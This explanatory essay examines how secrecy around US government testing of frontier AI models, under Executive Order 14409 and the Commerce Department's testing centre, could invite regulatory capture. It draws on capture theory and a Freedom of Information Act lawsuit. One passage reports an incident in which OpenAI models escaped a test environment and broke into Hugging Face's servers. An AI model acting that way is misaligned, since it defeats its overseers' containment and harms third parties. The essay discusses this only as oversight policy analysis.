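# How secrecy about frontier AI capability evaluations affects the risk of regulatory capture

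## What regulatory capture and capability evaluations are

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts consistently shift its regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and banks. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because governments test frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, before their developers start selling them. In the United States, the tests and most of their results are secret.

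In a simple version of such a test, a developer gives a government agency access to a finished model some weeks before its planned release. The agency's staff have the model try to break into computer networks, and it does this well enough to worry them. They can let the release go ahead or ask the developer to wait while it adds safeguards. Either way, only the agency, the developer and a few officials will know that the agency had this choice.

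Something close to this seems to happen already. VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he named neither the models nor a source for this, so outsiders cannot check it. By contrast, the developer Anthropic publicly announced on 30 November 2026 that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Because this delay was public, outsiders can argue about whether six weeks is enough. Secrecy prevents such debate, both about delays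 and about decisions not to ask for them.

### Telling capture from leniency

Most discussions of capture start from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese noted in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler, an economist at Chicago, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the state designs and runs it mainly for that industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. The state can offer an industry the use of its power to coerce. A rule that keeps newcomers out protects existing firms, whereas a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. So Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk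 airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every US state had by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had reason to want low limits. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks competed less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

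That pattern fits an industry buying its rules. It would also fit a legislature that listened to farmers and worried about its roads. An essay in ProMarket lists "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, as a plain overclaim, but the method has a deeper problem. Stigler wanted to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects, and nearly every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, took up this complaint and set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

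- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Their definition also requires the bending to be consistent or repeated, so a single decision is never enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict test will miss some real capture, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since such a body would come to share the railways' views as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected capture, but scholars have quoted it ever since as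 evidence that it happened. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the American case that comes closest to passing their test, falls short in their view because there is too little proof that the airlines caused the result.

Suppose the agency in the opening example allows the model's release without a delay, and the developer's head of policy used to work at the agency. Neither fact does much to show capture. The staff may have thought the existing safeguards were good enough, or that the model would help network defenders more than attackers. If the scheme is voluntary, they may have had no power to insist on a delay. A later disaster wouldn't prove capture either, because a reasonable gamble can end badly. The law professor James Kwak made this point in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) about the US bank regulators whose leniency preceded the crash of 2007–2009. He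 thought several of their decisions were indefensible, but many had plausible arguments behind them at the time.

Friendly meetings prove little either. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that although lobbying can be observed, finding influence requires estimating what the regulator would have done had nobody lobbied. A serious case against the agency would need a run of decisions. It would have to show a defensible threshold above which a model's release should be delayed, several models that crossed it and were released without delay, and some record of developers working to get that result.

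Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Stigler worried about rules that shut out rivals, but much of the recent alarm is about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get the rules or their enforcement weakened. An agency that let dangerous models through would be a case of corrosive capture. One that ran its checks so that only the largest developers could pass them quickly would be closer to Stigler's airline example.

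### The channels of influence

An agency can be captured without bribery. It may rely on the firm for information and lack the means to review it sceptically, which is an obvious worry when the developer has built the model and the testers have had it for a few weeks. Staff who hope for a job in the industry have a reason not to annoy it. An agency funded by the firms it oversees may also have a financial reason to please them. According to Kwak, the US Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying banks before the 2008 financial crisis by promising lax regulation. Firms can also threaten an agency with retaliation or back legislators who then put pressure on it.

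This last channel is harder to classify in the American case. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes employees of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, as reporting to the White House. Such an arrangement makes it easier to put political pressure on the testers. That pressure amounts to capture only where the industry is behind it, and a White House that pressures testers for its own reasons is a different problem.

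Kwak's own contribution is the idea of cultural capture. He argued that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as belonging to their own group, as having higher status, or as part of their social circle. He drew on experiments in which people trusted and rewarded members of their own group more, even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. He also told a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, and that person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

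This story is plausible, but it proves very little. Kwak wrote that in most cases it will be impossible to show that cultural capture determined a decision. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children go to school together. Carpenter and Moss make capture even harder to prove, since they count a shared outlook as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated it for private benefit at the public's expense. Under their definition, an agency could come to think exactly like the developers it tests without having been captured.

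### How an evaluation works, and what can stay hidden

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Governments run these evaluations mainly in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. Evaluators get access to the model, give it test tasks, score the results, and compare the score with a threshold to inform a decision. Different information can be kept secret at each step.

Testers need access to the model, which largely depends on the developer's consent, and even the fact that a test took place can stay hidden. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access under a voluntary framework. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British government's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies'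 new models.

The public learned in June 2026 that US intelligence agencies had tested Anthropic's Mythos model on classified government systems, but only because a senator mentioned it at a hearing and an anonymous official then spoke to the Associated Press. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders have no published record to show which account is right.

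For its tasks, Britain's institute, AISI, uses what it calls cyber ranges, which are small company networks with nobody defending them. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack. A tester can keep the whole method secret, including the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of tries it gets. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* acknowledges a real reason for this secrecy, which is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

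The tasks yield a score. In one round of AISI's tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a range named "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and another named "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and success against an undefended network is weak evidence of success against a defended one. The score also applies to only one version of the model, and AISI observed that a later version can change the results without any new release. Still, these results are public, so others can dispute them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that earlier American testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency. Tech Policy Press expects participating companies to learn how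 their own models score while the public does not.

An evaluation score can't determine how a model is regulated until someone decides what score is too high. In the American scheme, the threshold concerns hacking ability, and the NSA's director makes the determination. IAPS, a think tank, pointed out that the order doesn't specify what goes into the threshold or how much of it will be public. This may be the most important fact for assessing the risk of capture, because if the threshold is secret, an agency can raise it just as a favoured model approaches it, and no outsider will be able to show that the policy changed.

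Finally, the agency decides whether to do nothing, ask for fixes or a delay, or limit who may use the model. This decision is the hardest part to hide once a product has a public launch date. In June 2026, OpenAI said that, at the Trump administration's request, it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). But if the agency requests a delay before anyone has announced a launch date, there is no such public trace. Even when a restriction is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency was strict, lenient or arbitrary without seeing the score behind it.

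### Three grounds for secrecy

Officials can defend secrecy on several grounds, which protect different people. National security classification keeps information from adversaries. Trade secrecy keeps it from a company's competitors, and AI developers have a lot to protect. The Congressional Research Service expects those who join the American scheme to face probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attack tests. The confidentiality of internal deliberation protects officials, so that staff can write a blunt memo or lose an argument without the press reporting it.

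Each of these grounds for secrecy covers some parts of an evaluation much better than others. A set of working hacking tasks is a strong candidate for classification because it could help an attacker, which the bare fact that a test took place seldom would. A model's design is a trade secret, but its score on a government test is less clearly one. A memo arguing for a delay counts as deliberation, but the decision to delay does not. If an agency withholds everything, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public, the developer or itself.

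American law requires agencies to make these distinctions. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for classified material, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and for internal deliberations. Even where one applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, a rule that the US District Court for the District of Colorado has restated. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, relied on the Act when it sued four federal bodies on 1 September 2026 for records of the testing framework, as described in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wants the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the contracts. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, it has also asked for an injunction against withholding unclassified records.

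The government first responded with 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out, which the AI critic Gary Marcus published in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. None of this is evidence of capture, because an agency could have blanked out the same pages to protect either a list of exploits or a favoured developer.

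## Who sees the results of frontier AI evaluations

The US government publicly announced its first agreements to test frontier models, which its AI Safety Institute reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had led to the institute's creation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The public knew which companies had agreed to testing but had no promise of seeing the results.

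More people inside the government could see the evaluation results. In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called TRAINS to run joint tests and risk assessments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health among the first members. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

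President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

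### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave the testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Scores from those tests therefore apply to versions that ordinary customers never get.

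The agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government. NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported a plan to test the companies' models in those settings. Neither account gives the share of tests that would be classified.

The department then removed the announcement from its website. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relied on Reuters, the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's general site, which left out the specifics of the arrangement. Reuters got no immediate explanation from the department or the White House. CAISI was still evaluating models in July, after the deletion.

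### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of testing models before release. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

These agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests for hacking ability, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House's text of the order doesn't make clear who judges what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, later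 assumed that the NSA's director does, although the decision the order gives the director seems to be about the threshold.

The same agencies had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period comes before release to this first group of outside organisations, though people often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between the two releases.

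The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on government access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. Officials who test a model may therefore have a duty not to discuss what they learn, even if it is not classified. Developers also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

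Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Developers can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers did so, if the criteria were narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. The section doesn't require anyone to report to Congress or the public on individual models or on the programme as a whole.

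### The halt to publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the halt was a pause while the government put the order into effect. Five months later, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News that the centre was still not publishing its research.

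Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's part in them, but argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also pointed out that CAISI had published serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

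Despite the halt, on 23 July CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They tested it on AISI's "The Last Ones" cyber range, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts.

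For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. The written findings give a named Chinese model its own scores but report the leading American models mostly as a group. Readers can learn that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not how one American developer's model compares with another's.

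Fall had resigned that month. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His letter, on the website of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked for the specific reasons behind three actions that the press had reported:

- the removal of Burns and Fall from their posts;
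- the deletion of documents about the testing agreements;
- the block on publishing assessments.

He wanted answers by 1 September. The letter describes Fall in one place as having resigned and in another as one of two directors whom the White House reportedly ousted. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned.

Khanna's main concern was China. The administration's Action Plan required CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. If so, the restrictions also covered findings that would have embarrassed only foreign developers.

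### A framework that the public has not read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but wouldn't describe the framework's contents. The official implied that the framework wasn't classified but said this didn't oblige the White House to "broadcast" it (Axios, quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

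Protect Democracy alleged in its complaint that the government had shared the framework and the terms of related programmes with a select group of AI companies. This is a plaintiff's allegation, though a scheme that depends on developers volunteering would be hard to run without showing it to them. Protect Democracy also argued that companies outside the scheme can't know why the government left them out, and that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

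The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a related complaint in September. It asked for the standards, the requirements and an explanation of how the process works, arguing that keeping these confidential puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions of the framework.

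### Thirty records, none released

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for records. It also asked them to hurry. Ten days later, the cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group sued on 1 September.

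Protect Democracy argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, because each time a new model appears, officials can again apply rules that outsiders cannot read. It contrasted this secrecy with the disclosure that followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy wanted to know whether the government's framework tested for this kind of failure.

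The group bringing the suit said it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds, and the NSA is not a defendant. So even if the group won completely, the public would not learn the thresholds or any model's score, though it could learn the rules under which officials use them.

On 15 September the two sides filed a status report in which Protect Democracy reduced its request to four items:

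- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July;
- the documents that identify the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

The government answered on 30 October with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Protect Democracy posted both documents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews them.

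One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for national security (Exemption 1), material that another statute keeps confidential (Exemption 3), and deliberation and legal advice (Exemption 5). Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. The framework may contain classified passages, its classification status may have changed, or the official may have been wrong.

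Another record on the list is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, nine days before the order was signed. The government cited this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and withheld it under Exemption 5.

The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government again relied on Exemptions 1 and 3 for these, and also on Exemption 4, which covers commercial information. It said the names came from confidential customer lists that had gone to the cyber office for national security purposes. The records run from 25 June to 17 September. The first is from five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before the rules were finished. The index lists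 no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. The index confirms that the framework exists, that it is short, and that developers receive decisions about who may use a covered model. It doesn't show which developers take part, which models the framework covers or what it requires of developers.

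### The centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI changed its name during the lawsuit, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

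Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), drawing on a story in The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, which would have been around April, to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Kratsios and Cairncross also head two of the four bodies that Protect Democracy is suing.

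In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. Critics feared that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

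The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. NIST's director has been its acting head since Fall left. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to a new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In September, Trump asked leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

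### What Britain publishes

AISI does similar tests and publishes results for named models, including American ones. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI reported that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The blog AppSec Adventures summarises the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

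These figures let an outsider compare two models from one developer, or see that a later version of Mythos Preview completed six attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. AISI has also published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said it chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Its accounts describe the kinds of task and the limits of the simulations without revealing a working attack on a real system.

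However, publishing results doesn't give AISI a right to test models. It can examine an open-weight model once the developer releases it, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before launch. Kelly relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so that cooperation may be weakening. If AISI loses that access, the public will lose its main government source of scores for named American models before or around their release.

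### Who sees what

The table shows who had access in early December 2026. Its information about the framework's readers comes largely from Protect Democracy's allegations. The phrase "as appropriate" comes from the order, and the government has not published any rule for applying it.

| | Benchmark and threshold | Text of the framework | Results for a tested model | Decisions about a tested model |
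|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | No, classified | No, withheld in full | Only what the developer, AISI or the press makes known, plus group averages for American models in the Kimi K3 assessment | Only if the developer announces them or the press finds out |
| **Congress** | The order provides no route | Not as of September, according to Protect Democracy | No required reports, though Senator Warner knew of one classified test | No required reports |
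| **Rival developers** | As appropriate | Selected companies only | No more than the public, unless officials share assessments as appropriate | No more than the public |
| **Tested developer** | As appropriate | Yes, by Protect Democracy's account | As appropriate | Can ask whether its model is covered, and learns which partners officials have cleared |
| **Agencies** | The NSA and the agencies working with it | Yes, at least those that designed it | Yes for those doing the testing, though how widely they share results is unknown | The NSA's director determines whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials |

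## The case that secrecy invites capture

Critics of the American scheme argue that officials can more easily favour the companies they test when outsiders can't compare the test findings with the officials' decisions. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised this concern in Tech Policy Press two weeks after Trump signed the order. She focused more on the lack of oversight than on dishonesty among officials. The order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and requires no unclassified summary for legislators. Small companies, academics and journalists can't find out how the agencies set the threshold or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

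Hickok contrasted this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government relies on some mix of published criteria, public comment on proposed rules, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can review. If a regulator is lenient with one company, somebody may later notice. The AI order puts comparable judgements inside an intelligence agency, and Hickok expects this to strengthen such agencies "and a handful of powerful companies" while everyone else remains uninformed.

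The Freedom of Information Act still applies to the agencies, so she overstated one point when she said that nobody can use it to get the criteria or the results. However, Protect Democracy's lawsuit has got little out of the agencies so far.

### The complaint about large developers

On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Gold reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

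In the September coalition letter, which ARI led with the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than two dozen groups warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the use of their models. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left.

A company that knows roughly what the testers look for can prepare its model and plan its launch around the review, while its rivals have to guess. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* compared this to a race in which only some competitors know the rules. Smaller and open-source developers also told Nolan of a worry that customers might come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

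Three large developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also commented on a draft of the rules, according to The Next Web, although the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. Axios's *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that industry sent back marked-up changes to the text. If those changes put newcomers at a disadvantage, they would be an example of the capture Stigler described.

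However, the framework seems badly designed for keeping newcomers out. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. A small company that releases an open model therefore faces no review. Some of the people Nolan cited thought this exemption would help companies trying to catch up, while others thought it would push customers towards the closed models that officials had reviewed.

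The review also burdens the companies that take part, which have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it during the review. They may not have a copy of the rules, since Axios found that those in the process were "essentially relying on memory". But a developer can launch a model under this process without asking anybody, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new airline out of the market. Large companies do seem to have an advantage in information, but Nolan's article names no small developer that has lost business because of it.

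### How an agency can bury evidence

In *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole used a model to explain why a gap in information helps a regulated firm. The model has three players: a firm, an agency that regulates it, and Congress, which oversees the agency but depends on it for information.

The firm is a monopoly with either low or high underlying costs, and it can lower its final cost through effort. Congress sees the final cost but can't tell how much effort reduced it. A firm with low underlying costs can therefore pose as a high-cost firm, make less effort and still collect the payment meant for a high-cost firm. The gain from doing so is its "rent", written here as R.

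Sometimes the agency finds hard evidence of the firm's true costs. It can show this evidence to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. If the evidence shows low costs, the firm would pay up to R to keep the agency quiet.

Paying an official is inefficient, though. A bribe carries legal risks, entertainment is worth less to the official than cash, and many officials dislike betraying the public. Laffont and Tirole therefore assumed that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste. Let s₁ be the agency's income when it reports the evidence, and s₀ its income when it reports nothing. The agency stays honest if

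(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ R

To compensate the agency for its lost reward, the firm would have to spend at least as much as it would gain from silence.

Congress can satisfy this condition by paying the agency more for evidence. It can also reduce R by giving high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut their costs, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain by posing as one. In the model, Congress does both and the agency takes no bribes, but the public still pays for the threat of capture through the agency's rewards and through less efficient firms.

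According to the abstract of the published article, an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which the model measures by how much less Congress knows than the industry. Consumers who want low prices and high output have no such power in the basic model, because they would gain if the truth came out and so have no reason to pay for silence. A developer whose AI model has done alarmingly well on a hacking test is in the same position as the regulated firm. It wants the agency to say nothing, which the agency can easily do. A report that testers couldn't get an AI model to break into a network would look the same whether the model lacked the ability or the testers hadn't tried very hard.

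Paying the agency for evidence works only if Congress receives the evidence. Executive Order 14409 requires no reports to Congress on tested models, so legislators have little to reward. That leaves the fear of being found out. If an expected penalty takes the place of the lost reward, an official has a reason to soften a finding when

k × D > p × L

Here D is the firm's loss from an adverse finding, and k is the share of D that the firm can turn into benefits for the official. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, k equals 1/(1 + λ). The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone outside the agency discovers what the official did, and L is what the official would then lose.

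Suppose an adverse finding would cost a developer $100 million and an exposed official would lose $6 million in earnings, pension and reputation. Suppose also that k is 0.02, so the developer has to spend $50 to give the official a benefit worth $1. The table starts with these invented figures and then changes some of them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | k × D | p × L | The official |
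|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the work (p = 0.4) | 2.0 | 2.4 | Holds firm |
| Outsiders can see little (p = 0.1) | 2.0 | 0.6 | Gives way |
| Outsiders can see little, but the official is hard to influence (p = 0.1, k = 0.005) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Holds firm |
| Exposure is certain, but the favour is lawful and costs the official little (p = 1, L = 1.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | Gives way |

The first two rows differ only in secrecy, yet the official makes the opposite choice. This is the critics' argument in its simplest form. Heavier punishment could hardly make up for the difference, because at p = 0.1 the official would need to have more than $20 million to lose.

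But secrecy matters here only if it lowers p below one in three. A drop from 0.9 to 0.4 would leave the official's choice unchanged. The third row shows that a scrupulous official resists even under secrecy. Publicity may also raise D, because a company loses more from an adverse finding that its customers can read. Nobody has estimated any of these quantities for AI testing, so we can't conclude from the condition that American officials would give in.

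The value of p is especially hard to guess. Nolan reported that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews, so burying a finding would require several people to keep quiet. Officials have also often talked to reporters, and Senator Warner disclosed the result of at least one classified test. But a developer's rivals, who would have the strongest motive to expose a favour, see little more than the public does.

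The condition doesn't require the public to be the one that finds out. A congressional committee with security clearance would also raise p if it saw the results and could punish someone. The argument is therefore stronger against hiding results from every overseer than against hiding them only from the public.

### Influence without bribes

Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon. They gave more weight to hopes of a later job, friendships, and campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency. They added that an industry can reward an agency by not criticising it in public. Most of this is legal, which makes L small. An official may therefore give way even when everyone is watching, as the last row of the table shows.

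The Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget, and OpenAI, whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to raise it. OpenAI may just want competent testers, but the centre could still reasonably hesitate to antagonise one of its few influential supporters.

The NSA has a different kind of interest, because it uses at least one of the models it might have to judge. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" at the time, so the NSA presumably wanted the model quite badly. About six weeks later, the order gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered.

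Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that an administration official had already complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. This is weak evidence because the government was in an open dispute with the company, but the official's complaint describes much the same worry.

Using a model might not make the NSA lenient, however. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might want to keep the tool to itself, and so press for a longer delay than public safety requires. That would also go against the public interest, but it wouldn't be capture, because the delay would hurt the developer too.

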